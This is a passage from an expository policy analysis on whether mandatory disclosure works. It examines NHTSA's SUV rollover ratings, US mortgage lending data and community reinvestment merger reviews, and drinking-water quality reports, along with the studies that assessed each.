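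Congress reacted within three months with the TREAD Act of November 2000, which ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, to develop a driving test for rollover, run it on new vehicles and publish the results.

NHTSA's *Consumer Information Regulations; Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rollover Prevention* (2000) proposed the star ratings on June 1, two months before the recall. The agency had also proposed rollover labels in 1994, but Congress forbade it to finish that rule until it had reviewed a study of how best to inform car buyers about safety. The tire deaths led Congress to support the policy it had previously held up.

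NHTSA had considered a minimum stability standard but dropped the idea in 1994. It estimated that a fairly demanding standard would prevent 63 deaths and 61 serious injuries, and that few if any compact SUVs could meet it. The agency was unwilling to eliminate a popular type of vehicle for that benefit, so it decided to tell buyers about the risk instead. Consumer groups and the insurance industry's safety institute objected in 2000 that information was not enough.

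### From two measurements to a star rating

The original rating depends on one number, the static stability factor, which measures how top-heavy a vehicle is. It is half the track width (T, the distance between the centers of the left and right tires) divided by the height of the center of gravity (H):

Static stability factor = T ÷ 2H.

When a vehicle slides sideways into a curb, its momentum tips it over the wheels that hit. A higher center of gravity gives that momentum more leverage. The vehicle's weight holds it down, and a wider track gives the weight more leverage. For a rigid vehicle with no springs, the static stability factor equals the sideways acceleration, in multiples of gravity, at which the vehicle starts to roll.

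The 1998 Chevrolet Blazer, a four-wheel-drive SUV, serves as an example. Heydinger, Bixel and colleagues (1999), in *Measured Vehicle Inertial Parameters*, list its track as 1.445 meters at the front and 1.405 at the rear, an average of 1.425. Walz (2005), in *Trends in the Static Stability Factor of Passenger Cars, Light Trucks*, gives the Blazer a factor of 1.09, which implies a center of gravity about 65 centimeters above the road:

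1.425 ÷ (2 × 0.654) = 1.09.

To turn the factor into a risk, NHTSA compared 100 vehicle models with police reports on about 185,000 single-vehicle crashes in six states, and adjusted for differences in drivers and roads. The result was an equation:

Rollovers per single-vehicle crash = 13.25 × e^(−3.3731 × factor).

This gives the Blazer a 34% risk that a single-vehicle crash would end in a rollover. The 1998 Explorer, with a factor of 1.06, has a risk of 37%. The Trailblazer, which Chevrolet introduced for 2002, has a factor of 1.18 and a risk of 25%. With its existing track width, the Blazer would need a center of gravity five centimeters lower to reach 1.18.

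NHTSA's final decision of January 2001, *Consumer Information Regulations; Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rollover Resistance*, set a star scale for rollover resistance. The Blazer falls in the two-star band and the Trailblazer in the three-star band.

| Stars | Static stability factor | Risk of rollover in a single-vehicle crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 or less | 40% or more |
| 2 | 1.04 to 1.12 | 30% to 40% |
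| 3 | 1.13 to 1.24 | 20% to 30% |
| 4 | 1.25 to 1.44 | 10% to 20% |
| 5 | 1.45 or more | Less than 10% |

The stars describe what is likely to happen once a vehicle has crashed. They don't predict whether it will crash.

The driving test that Congress ordered took effect with model year 2004. A driver takes a heavily loaded vehicle to 35 to 50 miles per hour, and the steering then turns sharply one way and back. The vehicle has "tipped up" if both inside wheels lift at least two inches off the pavement at the same time. The stability factor still counts for much more in the rating than the test result, because about 95% of rollovers happen when a vehicle trips over something such as a curb or a ditch, which the driving test does not simulate. In an example NHTSA gave consumers, a vehicle with a stability factor of 1.20 has a 19% rollover risk and four stars if it does not tip up, and a 22%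 risk and three stars if it does.

Under the older scale, a stability factor of 1.20 earned three stars. An SUV could therefore gain a star in 2004 without any change to its design, so the stability factor is a better guide than the number of stars to what carmakers did over the years.

### Why the score is hard to game

Under the 1994 labeling plan, carmakers would have tested their own vehicles, decided how to group their models, and reported the results to NHTSA. Under the program NHTSA adopted, the agency obtains the vehicles and has them measured. A company may pay to have an extra version rated, but a laboratory approved by NHTSA buys and tests the vehicle. Pai (2017), in *Trends and Rollover-Reduction Effectiveness of Static Stability Factor in Passenger Vehicles*, explains that testers average eight measurements of track width and four of the height of the center of gravity, which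 they can measure to within about half a percent.

The government produces and publishes the rollover figures, so carmakers are disclosers only in a loose sense. A company that reports on itself can choose a flattering sample, method or grouping, and has a motive to do so. Outside testing removes that choice, but the restaurant inspectors who rounded scores up to an A show that independence isn't always enough. Measuring a center of gravity leaves much less room for judgment than inspecting a kitchen.

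The choice of measure also helps. Honda and the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, warned that companies would "design for the test" and make small changes to get just over a cut-off. NHTSA saw no reason to discourage this, because a wider or lower vehicle is less likely to roll over. It had rejected a tilting-table test partly because a carmaker could improve its score by changing the suspension in ways that made the vehicle handle worse, and had rejected the "stability margin" partly because a carmaker could improve it by fitting tires with less grip. The driving test is probably easier to game than the stability factor, because it is a single known maneuver that a vehicle either passes or fails.

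Carmakers attacked the stability factor, the geometric measurement behind the ratings. In 1973 General Motors had suggested using the same kind of measurement to inform customers about rollover, as an alternative to regulation. But in 2000 the Alliance argued that the stability factor explained only 3% to 8% of the variation in rollovers between vehicles, and that drivers and roads mattered far more. For example, SUVs might roll over more often because young men drove them fast on country roads.

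NHTSA tested this with its crash data. The stability factor, with an adjustment for differences between states, explained 73% of the variation in rollover rates between models. Information on drivers and roads, with the same adjustment, explained 58%, and everything together explained 88%. The agency traced the Alliance's low figure to an extra variable that separated collisions with pedestrians, animals and parked vehicles from other single-vehicle crashes. A vehicle that hits a deer on the road has nothing to trip over, so this variable outweighed all the others. NHTSA was right to set that comparison aside, because it has little to do with which vehicle is safer when it leaves the road.

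### What buyers saw

The ratings first appeared on NHTSA's website in January 2001, covering 24 vehicles, and then in its brochure *Buying a Safer Car* that April. In 2000 the agency was distributing about 600,000 brochures a year, and its safety-rating pages had about a million visitors. Americans were buying around 17 million new cars and light trucks a year, so even if every brochure had gone to a different buyer, only about one buyer in 28 would have had one.

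People in NHTSA's focus groups wanted the information on a label at the dealership as well as in a brochure. The agency chose a website and a brochure instead because they were quicker to set up, and because a label about rollover alone might mislead people about a vehicle's overall safety. In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring safety stars on the window stickers of vehicles built from September 2007 on.

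Most of the improvement in SUVs' stability came before rollover ratings appeared on stickers, so the stickers cannot explain most of it. A review of Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* in The American Prospect nevertheless presents the ratings as a success. According to the review, buyers saw the stars on the sticker when the information could sway them, and the industry responded with more stable vehicles.

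Buyers had reason to value the information, since the focus groups underestimated how many people rollovers killed and were surprised by the real number. An early version left some people unsure whether more stars were better or worse, so NHTSA simplified its explanation. It also changed the name from "Rollover Rating" to "Rollover Resistance Rating," which seemed to help people understand what the stars measured.

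Ford and Suzuki wanted NHTSA to rate only whole classes of vehicle, such as SUVs or minivans. This would have removed most of the incentive to improve, because a carmaker that built a more stable SUV would have received the same rating as its rivals. NHTSA rated individual models instead. It accepted that many buyers decide early that they want an SUV, but its research usually found a range of two or three stars within each class, so those buyers could still choose a safer SUV.

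There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of buyers who used the rollover stars, and no data like the tax records that showed how diners responded to restaurant grades. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told NHTSA in a letter (IIHS 2001) that publishing the factors had helped alert consumers to differences between types of vehicle, but this does not show that people bought different vehicles.

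### Why carmakers were slow to respond

Carmakers are well placed to notice what customers think because they count each model's sales every month, survey buyers and follow the press. Sales figures are hard to interpret, since an SUV may lose customers over its price, styling or fuel costs. Press coverage is easier to interpret because an article about a two-star rating identifies both the vehicle and the problem.

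Every carmaker that discussed rollover with NHTSA before the ratings began said it knew the stability factor of each vehicle it built. Carmakers therefore learned nothing new about their products from the stars, unlike some factories that cut their toxic emissions after the law made them add up the total for the first time. The ratings made the figures visible to buyers and journalists too. A carmaker could also work out how many stars a planned vehicle would get, so it didn't have to wait for sales to fall before responding. In January 2001 NHTSA said it believed the star levels it had proposed seven months earlier might already have become design goals, and gave this as one reason for not changing them.

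Automakers take much longer to act on a rollover rating than to notice it. A restaurant owner can throw out spoiled food the same day, but a new vehicle typically takes three to four years to design. Widening a compact SUV's track by 10% adds nearly six inches and requires substantial changes to the chassis and new bodywork to cover the wheels. Lowering the vehicle can reduce the ground clearance that some buyers want. A design then stays in production for years, as with the Blazer, which kept the same stability factor from 1991 to 2003.

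If Chevrolet or Ford had begun designing a vehicle in response to 2001 sales, it would have reached dealers as roughly a 2005 model. Walz, who evaluated the trend in stability factors for NHTSA, therefore thought the ratings' effect on the market was unlikely to have changed those factors by model year 2003.

### How SUVs changed

SUVs became more stable. The table combines Walz's averages up to 2003 with Pai's from 2005, both weighted by sales. Crossovers are SUVs built like passenger cars, while older SUV designs are built like trucks. The last column gives the sales-weighted share of tested SUVs that tipped up in the driving test.

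| Model year | All SUVs | Truck-based SUVs | Crossovers | Pickup trucks | SUVs that tipped up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.18 | No test |
| 2000 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.18 | No test |
| 2001 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.18 | No test |
| 2003 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.18 | No test |
| 2005 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.20 | 33% |
| 2007 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.20 | 5% |
| 2008 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 0% |
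| 2013 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 0% |

Carmakers improved their rollover ratings partly by redesigning trucks to sit lower and wider. NHTSA described one SUV whose makers lowered its center of gravity by about two inches and widened its track while increasing its ground clearance. The redesign raised its rating by at least one star and undercut the industry's argument that a more stable SUV would no longer be an SUV.

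Pai estimates that in light trucks and vans, each 0.01 increase in the static stability factor reduces the odds of a single-vehicle crash beginning with a rollover by 5.75%. Compounded over the rise from 1.11 to 1.21, the reduction is about 45%.

The timing makes it hard to credit the ratings with the improvement. The average SUV's static stability factor rose by 0.06 between 2000 and 2003, before carmakers could have redesigned vehicles in response to sales, and by only 0.04 over the next ten years. Chevrolet must have settled the basic shape of the 2002 Trailblazer before NHTSA published its first ratings. Carmakers may have anticipated the ratings, because the agency had been discussing rollover labels since 1994, but they also had other reasons to build more stable vehicles.

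### Crossovers, fuel, lawsuits and stability control

The growth of crossovers is the most visible alternative explanation. Their share of new SUVs rose from 5.5% in 1997 to 15.4% in 2000, before any ratings existed, and to 36.8% in 2003. Many buyers liked them for reasons unrelated to rollover, such as a more comfortable ride.

Walz's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the shift contributed. Between 2000 and 2003 crossovers' share of SUV sales rose by 21.4 percentage points, and in 2000 their factor was 0.09 higher than that of truck-based SUVs. The change in what people bought therefore added about 0.02 to the average:

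0.214 × 0.09 = 0.019.

Each type also improved by 0.03, for a total improvement of about 0.05. (Walz's published averages rise by 0.06 because the data covered more of the crossovers in 2003.) By this estimate, crossovers' growing popularity explains about two-fifths of the improvement and more stable designs explain the rest. The split is uncertain because the figure for crossovers in 2000 comes from only four models.

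Fuel prices later also favored smaller and lighter vehicles, as gasoline cost more than twice as much in the summer of 2008 as in 2000. But they can't explain why crossovers began to spread in the late 1990s, when gasoline was cheap. People injured in rollovers were also suing carmakers before the ratings began, and a large jury award gave a company a reason to improve stability whether or not its customers looked at the ratings.

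The fall in tip-ups probably has more to do with electronic stability control, which automatically brakes individual wheels when a vehicle starts to skid. Between 2005 and 2008 the share of SUVs that tipped up fell from 33% to zero, while the average stability factor rose by only 0.01, a change in shape too small to account for much of the drop. Pai estimates that when a light truck or van has a single-vehicle crash, the odds that the crash begins with a rollover are 69% lower with stability control. Stability control also prevents some of these crashes.

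Ratings may have encouraged carmakers to install stability control. The original stars gave no credit for it, despite objections from BMW, Toyota and a company that made the systems, but NHTSA's brochure listed the vehicles that offered it. The 2004 driving test gave carmakers a reason to use stability control to avoid a tip-up. But NHTSA was also preparing to require the technology. It issued the rule in 2007 and phased in the requirement until all new light vehicles were covered in 2011, so carmakers that installed stability control early may have been preparing for the law.

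Nobody appears to have separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of these other causes. Walz concluded that carmakers were "responding to the marketplace," but the evidence for this was the trend itself. Pai measured how much stability reduces rollovers but did not examine why vehicles became more stable.

Pickup trucks give some reason for doubt. NHTSA rated them on the same star scale, but their average factor was 1.18 in both 2000 and 2013. Pai suggests that the growing popularity of heavy-duty models may have kept the average from rising. If buyers wanted larger trucks more than extra stars, the ratings gave carmakers little reason to change the trucks. A firmer test would need a comparison group of unrated vehicles, but NHTSA began rating cars, SUVs, pickups and vans in the same year.

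## Mortgage lending data in the United States

American banks have had to publish figures on their mortgage lending since 1975, but borrowers hardly use these figures. A family looking for a mortgage learns little from a table of the loans each bank made in each neighborhood. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992) describes applicants choosing a lender for reasons such as its location, rates and fees. Fung and colleagues also concluded that borrowers did not use the data to choose a bank, but they ranked the policy as highly effective because campaign groups and bank regulators used the data.

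### From neighborhoods to applicants

In the 1960s and 1970s, activists accused banks of redlining, or refusing to lend in certain neighborhoods regardless of the applicant's merits. Gale Cincotta of Chicago, one of the most prominent, founded two organizations that documented banks' withdrawal from inner-city areas. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Lending Practices to Reduce Discrimination* recounts that Cincotta found an ally in Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Banks opposed Proxmire's disclosure bill, but it passed the Senate 47 to 45 and the House 177 to 147.

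In the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, Congress stated that some lenders had contributed to the decline of certain areas by failing to provide qualified applicants with adequate home financing on reasonable terms. The Act required banks to report how many home loans they made and where the properties were, in order to inform "citizens and public officials."

These reports were of little use at first. Anyone who wanted to compare banks had to collect the figures from each one, until a 1980 law required a council of federal bank regulators to compile them. The figures also covered only the loans banks had made. If a bank made 200 loans in a white neighborhood and 20 in a Black one, it might have been rejecting Black applicants or receiving few applications from them.

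In 1989, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, part of the US central bank, found that Black neighborhoods received 24% fewer mortgages, relative to the number of owner-occupied homes, than white neighborhoods with similar income and wealth. They could not tell whether the cause was lenders, real estate agents, sellers, or residents who did not try to buy.

Congress closed this gap the same year, in a law that dealt mainly with the savings and loan crisis. Community groups had lobbied for better data. The law required lenders to report every application, whether they approved it, and the applicant's race, sex and income. It also covered more types of lender.

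The first of the new figures, for 1990, came out in October 1991. Nationally, lenders had rejected Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. In Boston, they had rejected high-income minority applicants more often than low-income white ones. Lenders replied that the data left out credit histories, debts and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, all of which they legitimately consider. The figures could not show that a bank had discriminated, although they could embarrass it.

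### How mergers gave campaign groups leverage

A campaign group with mortgage data that reflected badly on a bank had few ways to make the bank respond. Its members might have little money on deposit, and the bank had already decided it could do without much of the neighborhood's business. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 gave these groups a better opportunity to press banks to change. It requires banks to help meet the credit needs of the communities where they have offices, including lower-income neighborhoods, and directs regulators to consider a bank's record of doing so when it applies to merge with or buy another bank.

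The action cycle began when a bank reported its lending and a group calculated how much of it went to minority or lower-income borrowers. When the bank announced a merger, the group petitioned regulators to block it. The petition gave the reason for the complaint, so the bank's managers did not have to guess it, as a carmaker must when sales fall. They could then promise more lending to improve their chances of approval.

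A complaint about a bank's lending mattered more when the bank was seeking approval for a merger. Suppose a bank expects a merger to save it $20 million a year. If a complaint would delay approval by six months, the bank would lose $10 million, so it has reason to spend up to that amount on a lending program that secures approval on time. Without a merger, the same complaint might bring only some bad publicity.

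Regulators took more than a decade to make the threat credible. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the Federal Reserve first used this power in 1989, when it denied a merger request from Continental Illinois National Bank and Trust Company of Chicago because the bank had not met its community reinvestment requirements. The decision shook the banking industry. The new application data did not yet exist, so even the older, cruder figures could matter once a regulator was willing to deny a merger.

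The decision came when many banks wanted to merge. *Trends in Home Purchase Lending* (Avery, Bostic and colleagues, 1999) counts 2,839 banks and savings associations acquired between 1993 and 1997, 21% of the total. Any bank that hoped to grow by buying others had to expect regulators to examine its lending record.

Some groups negotiated lending agreements directly with banks, which had drawbacks. Fung and colleagues report that some groups abused merger reviews to get good deals for themselves, an unintended effect of the policy. They also point out that banks can misread what groups want, for example by lending to fairly prosperous people in an inner-city area when the groups are more concerned about its poorer residents. Such loans would improve a bank's figures for the neighborhood without helping those poorer residents.

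In *Time to Change Bank Merger Reviews*, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an association of campaign groups, asks regulators to make merger approvals conditional on the agreements banks make beforehand and to check regularly whether banks keep them.

### The Boston study

The 1990 figures did not show whether lenders were discriminating or responding to weaker applications. The Boston Fed tried to settle this by asking the area's 131 most active mortgage lenders for 38 additional facts about each applicant. The final sample contained more than 700 Black and Hispanic applicants and about 2,300 white ones.

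The researchers could not inspect the lenders' files because the Boston Fed was not the lenders' main regulator. But they told the lenders that their answers might go to their main regulators, which gave the lenders a reason to be accurate that a campaign group could not have given them.

Lenders were partly right, because minority applicants had, on average, weaker credit histories, heavier debts and larger loans relative to the value of the home. In the version of the study published in 1996, lenders rejected 28% of minority applicants, 18 percentage points more than white applicants. Based on the study's model, lenders would have rejected an estimated 20% of white applicants with the same characteristics as the minority applicants. Financial and other differences therefore explained about 10 of the 18 points. According to the Boston Fed's (2020) summary of the study, a gap of just over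 8 points remained.

The 1992 version reported rates of 17% and 11%. Both were lower because it started from the characteristics of white applicants, who had stronger applications.

Munnell and colleagues also suggested how the gap arose. Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with flawless credentials, but fewer than 20% of borrowers had no blemish. Loan officers could excuse a flaw, such as high debts, by pointing to a strength, such as a large down payment, and they seemed more willing to do this for white applicants.

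A government examiner reading individual files would struggle to detect this pattern, because nearly every rejected application contains a plausible reason for rejection. It appears only when someone compares many applications. Disclosure therefore made up for a weakness in ordinary inspection, although the published figures were not enough on their own.

### Default rates and data errors

The most persistent objection was that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers they accepted should default less often than white borrowers. The economist Gary Becker and the journalists Peter Brimelow and Leslie Spencer made versions of this argument in 1993. The Boston study's figures showed similar foreclosure rates in white and minority neighborhoods, which the critics took as evidence that lenders were not discriminating.

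Tootell, who co-wrote the study, replied that year that average default rates cannot show whether banks discriminate. Suppose a bank accepts white applicants with up to a 5% chance of default but minority applicants only up to 4%. It lends to 100 white borrowers, 80 with a 1% risk and 20 with a 5% risk, for an average of 1.8%. It also lends to 100 minority borrowers, 20 with a 1% risk and 80 with a 4% risk, for an average of 3.4%. The minority borrowers are more likely to default on average, even though the bank held them to a stricter standard. To detect discrimination, researchers need data on rejected applicants, which default records don't include.

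The data errors were a more serious problem. In Reason's *Regulation* (1994), critics cite David Horne's finding that examiners found errors in 58% of the applications that lenders had denied but the Boston model predicted they would approve. This figure does not apply to the whole sample. Errors are likely to be unusually common in these cases, because a mistyped income can itself make a denial look surprising.

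Day and Liebowitz (1998), in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities*, reported that the effect of race disappeared once they removed inconsistent entries and extreme values. They concluded that irregularities in the data, combined with the usual research method, appeared to have biased the results. Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, also found many miscoded or unusual records. But the effect of race remained when it repeated the analysis using only clean data, according to American Banker's *Fannie Mae review of Boston Fed study confirms loan bias*.

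The finding has held up better than the claim that restaurant grades cut food poisoning in Los Angeles. It still depends on the researchers having measured everything relevant that loan officers knew, which nobody can fully verify. It also covers only one city in one year.

Browne and Tootell wrote in 1995 that the study had led many lenders to re-examine their practices and federal agencies to change how they examined banks for discrimination. Both had worked on the study, so they had an interest in presenting it as important, but the agencies' changes were on the public record.

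### How much minority lending grew

Home purchase lending to minorities rose sharply between 1993 and 2000. *The 25th Anniversary of the Community Reinvestment Act* (2002), which Fung and colleagues summarize, reports that loans to Black borrowers rose by 94%, to Hispanic borrowers by 140% and to other minorities by 92%. Minority borrowers' share of all home purchase loans grew from 17% to 25%.

Part of this growth reflects a general boom, which explains roughly a quarter of the gain for minority borrowers. For every 100 loans made in 1993, 17 went to minority borrowers. If lending to them grew by 110%, a figure between those for the separate groups, they received about 36 loans in 2000. That was a quarter of the total, so there were about 144 loans in all, and other borrowers received 108, up about 30% from 83 in 1993. At that rate, minority borrowers would have gained only 5 loans instead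 of 19.

If the aim was equal treatment, the number of loans was an incomplete measure of success. Subprime lending, in which people with weaker credit pay higher interest rates, also grew rapidly in these years. The published data recorded whether a lender approved an application but not the price of the loan, so an overpriced loan counted the same as a fair one.

### Whether disclosure caused the growth

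Researchers have no good figures from before the policy, because the policy itself produced the statistics they would need to evaluate it. Lenders did not report applicants' race until the 1990 data, and most of the largest independent mortgage companies, which made about a third of home purchase loans in metropolitan areas, entered the data only in 1993.

*Have the doors opened wider?* (Bostic and Surette, 2000) avoided this problem by using a general household survey. In that survey, homeownership rose between 1989 and 1998 from 37.7% to 42.4% among Black families and from 39.4% to 43.1% among Hispanic families. It rose less among White families, from 66.5% to 69.2%.

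They first estimated how income, age, education and other family characteristics related to owning a home in 1989. They then applied those relationships to the families of 1998 to estimate how changes in these characteristics alone would have affected homeownership. For the poorer two-fifths of families, they estimated a slight fall. Homeownership in this group actually rose, so something other than the families' own circumstances must have caused the increase.

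New regulation is one possible explanation. But mortgage rates were also low, lenders had begun to use computerized credit scores, and the government had set targets for Fannie Mae and a similar company, Freddie Mac, to support loans to lower-income buyers. Bostic and Surette say they cannot rule out that such changes mattered as much as regulation or more.

Bostic and Surette also give a reason to doubt that the Reinvestment Act caused the increase in minority lending. According to Fung and colleagues, they found that most of the increase came from banks outside the Act. Bostic and Surette themselves write only that "much" of the increase in lending to minorities and lower-income borrowers came either from lenders outside the Act or from covered banks lending where they had no branches and so no duties under it. Their evidence comes from Avery and colleagues, who found that fewer than half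 of the home loans in any community came from banking organizations with an office there.

This weakens the case that the merger threat was the main cause, but it does not show that disclosure was unimportant. Independent mortgage companies had to publish their lending data even though the Reinvestment Act did not apply to them. They may have feared bad publicity or a discrimination lawsuit, or they may simply have seen a profitable market. Nobody seems to have established which. Bostic and Surette add that lenders may have learned skills from programs under the Act and then used them when lending elsewhere.

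The evidence is stronger for banks that wanted to merge. *Regulatory Incentives and Consolidation* (2002), a working paper later published in a journal (Bostic, Paulson and colleagues 2005), examined whether banks improved their lending record before buying another bank. The larger the share of a bank's mortgages that went to lower-income people or neighborhoods, the more likely the bank was to make an acquisition the following year. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of such lending raised that likelihood by 0.8 percentage points.

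Three further results suggest that banks were preparing for review, rather than that successful, growing banks simply lent more to everyone and also bought more competitors. The pattern appeared among banks that bought others, whose records regulators examined, but not among the banks they bought. It was strongest among big banks, which attracted the most scrutiny, and it grew between 1991 and 1995, as scrutiny increased. This is good evidence that banks responded in anticipation of review, though it concerns borrowers' income rather than their race.

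Avery and colleagues found something similar after mergers. Merging banks made substantially fewer home loans in the areas where they had offices, but the typical merging bank made a larger share of those loans to lower-income and minority borrowers.

More recent research still focuses on the Reinvestment Act. One study, described by its author for the Cato Institute, examines whether the 1995 reforms to the Act increased the supply of mortgages and pushed up house prices from 1998 to 2006. Disclosure was already required before those reforms, so such a study can isolate the effect of the legal pressure but not the effect of publishing the data. No study appears to isolate the effect of disclosure, and one would be hard to design because Congress expanded the reporting rule for the whole country at once.

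### Prices and the present rule

Campaign groups turned their attention to subprime and predatory lending after access to loans improved. Regulators amended the rules in 2002, and from 2004 lenders had to report the price of loans whose interest rates exceeded a set threshold. The Federal Reserve began using these figures in 2005 to decide which lenders to examine more closely for discrimination. By 2009, banking regulators had referred more than 100 lenders to the Justice Department for possible violations of fair-lending laws, according to a congressional audit cited by the Transparency Policy Project.

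The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, took over the reporting rule. In May 2026, PolicyRisk's *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA)* described the rule as still in force, with most mortgage lenders reporting the outcome of every application along with the applicant's race, sex and income.

### What disclosure did without legal power

Some of the policy's effects did not depend on a regulator's power over mergers. In 1988, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution drew national attention to redlining with a series called "The Color of Money." The 1990 figures showed such clear racial differences in rejection rates that lenders had to explain them. Fung and colleagues also report that some banks, without outside pressure, used the data to find customers in inner-city areas that they had overlooked.

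These effects changed what people knew and argued about. The best evidence that banks changed their lending comes from banks preparing for mergers, which regulators could block. But that power also depended on the data, because without published figures a campaign group would have struggled to show regulators that a bank's record was poor.

Published lending data and merger reviews together put much less pressure on lenders that had no plans to merge. Such banks could wait out critical newspaper stories, and independent mortgage companies were not reviewed under the Community Reinvestment Act. As these companies and out-of-town banks took over more of the market, merger reviews covered a shrinking share of the loans in the published data.

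## Drinking-water reports to customers who cannot switch

American households cannot choose who supplies their tap water, because nearly all of the country's 49,000 or so community water systems (utilities that serve the same people all year) are the only supplier in their area. Since 1999, these utilities have had to give customers a yearly report on what is in the water and whether it exceeded any legal limits. A customer who dislikes the report has less leverage than the campaign groups that used mortgage data, because few water utilities seek mergers that a regulator could block.

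Customers can buy bottled water, but this hardly hurts the utility. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, estimate how little it could lose. Households use about 70% of their water indoors, about 20% of indoor water comes from faucets, and about two-thirds of faucet water is cold:

0.7 × 0.2 × 0.67 ≈ 0.09.

Much of that 9% goes to cooking, washing hands and brushing teeth. Even if people drank a third of it and replaced all of that with bottled water, the utility would sell only about 3% less water. Governments own about half of the utilities, and most private ones are nonprofits, so a small drop in sales matters less to them than to a restaurant. Customers can still telephone the utility, complain at a public meeting or vote against the officials who run it.

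### What the reports contain and who receives them

Congress ordered the reports in 1996, when it amended the Safe Drinking Water Act. The Transparency Policy Project links the law to a 1993 disease outbreak in Milwaukee. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the detailed rule in August 1998, and the first reports, covering 1998, came out in 1999.

Each report must describe where the water comes from and list every regulated contaminant the utility detected, even at legal levels. For each contaminant, it gives the highest reading, the range of readings, the legal limit and a health goal. *EPA 2027 Consumer Confidence Report Rule Revisions*, a guidance page from the Massachusetts environmental agency (MassDEP), includes a model entry for fluoride with a highest reading of 1.1 parts per million and a limit of 4. The utility must also list its violations and explain their possible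 health effects. Customers can compare their water with the legal limits, but the report gives no overall grade that they could compare with the next town's.

How a utility must deliver its report depends on how many people it serves. The last column shows the number of utilities in Baker and colleagues' national sample.

| People served | How the utility must share its report | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
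| Up to 500 | Tell customers it is available on request | 25,847 |
| 501 to 9,999 | Publish it locally, for example in a newspaper | 16,906 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | Mail it to every customer | 3,732 |
| 100,000 or more | Mail it and post it online | 415 |

According to EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations Consumer Confidence Reports* (2024), utilities must generally mail the reports to customers, but those serving fewer than 10,000 people may obtain a waiver. Since 2013 the agency has also let utilities send customers a link instead of a paper copy. Customers are the people who pay the bill, so a tenant whose landlord pays for water may never receive a report, although utilities must make some effort to reach such people.

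The yearly reports come too late to help anyone avoid contaminated water. A utility that broke a limit in January 1998 could wait until mid-1999 to disclose the violation in its report. Other rules require separate, faster warnings about dangerous contamination. The yearly report can protect customers mainly by making the utility more careful.

### The Massachusetts study

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, used the size thresholds to test whether this happens. They followed 517 Massachusetts utilities from 1990 to 2003. All had to compile a report, but only those serving 10,000 people or more had to mail it to every customer. Bennear and Olmstead compared how violations changed in the two groups after the rule took effect.

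The policy reduced violations at the larger utilities by an estimated 30% to 44%. These utilities had averaged about one violation every two years before 1998, so the reduction amounts to roughly one fewer violation per utility every five to seven years.

Health violations fell further, by 40% to 57%. A utility commits a health violation when its water exceeds a contaminant limit or when it fails to treat the water as required. Most other violations are procedural, such as missing a scheduled test, so the larger fall in health violations suggests that managers did more than improve their paperwork.

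This is a difference-in-differences comparison, so it rules out causes that affected large and small utilities alike, such as a wet year or stricter state enforcement, and permanent differences between utilities, such as larger ones having more engineers. Bennear and Olmstead's model also let violations change with a utility's size after 1998, so the estimated effect of the reports would not include bigger utilities simply improving faster than smaller ones. To bias the estimate, some other cause would have to begin at about the same time and affect utilities differently on either side of the 10,000 line.

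Two other policy changes could have distorted the comparison between larger and smaller utilities. The 1996 law also created a fund of $15 million a year for technical help to utilities serving up to 10,000 people. Spread evenly, this came to less than $350 per utility each year, and it would have reduced violations at the smaller utilities, making the effect of mailing look smaller than it was. New federal standards that took effect in 2002 are harder to rule out as an explanation because they applied differently to utilities of different sizes, and the Massachusetts data include 2002 and 2003.

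### Cleaner water or more samples

Utilities collect their own samples, so a fall in recorded violations does not necessarily mean cleaner water. The limit they break most often is for coliform bacteria, which can indicate that germs have entered the system. During the years of the study, a utility taking at least 40 samples a month broke this limit if more than 5% tested positive. If 3 of 40 samples were positive (7.5%), the utility could take 25 more, and if those were all clean, the share would drop to 3 of 65 (4.6%), removing the violation without any change in the water.

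Massachusetts utilities took extra samples to avoid violations. In *Sampling Out* (2009), Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe examined monthly records from more than 500 utilities between 1993 and 2003. The utilities most likely to avoid a violation by taking extra samples were also the most likely to take them, and without those samples there would have been significantly more violations. But *Beyond Violations*, a study of water regulation in Brazil, points out that extra testing may also come from well-funded suppliers that care about quality.

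Oversampling could explain the Massachusetts result only if it became more common after 1998, mainly at utilities that had to mail their reports. Evidence that it occurred between 1993 and 2003 does not show whether it increased in this way. Publicity can also make testing more honest. UMass Amherst describes research in which questionable lead readings nearly vanished across the country after the contamination of tap water in Flint, Michigan, became a national scandal. The researchers did not allege deliberate fraud, but some utilities had apparently been testing lower-risk homes or collecting samples in ways that missed lead.

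### The national re-test

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead repeated the test on 46,900 utilities across the country, using data from 1990 to 2001. They matched each utility above a size threshold with one below it that shared its region, ownership type and water source and had a similar record of violations.

The clearest effect appeared at 500 people, the point at which a utility has to publish its report instead of supplying it on request. Above this line, utilities averaged 0.127 health violations a year before the policy and 0.103 afterward. At the matched smaller utilities, the average rose from 0.117 to 0.132. The estimated effect is therefore:

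(0.103 − 0.127) − (0.132 − 0.117) = −0.039.

The full statistical model gives the same figure, which means about 39 fewer violations a year for every 1,000 utilities, a reduction of 33%. More than a third of this comes from violations rising at the smaller utilities, so the estimate assumes that they would otherwise have risen at the larger ones too. Baker and colleagues found no effect in placebo tests with false starting dates from 1994 to 1997, which suggests that the two groups had been following similar trends.

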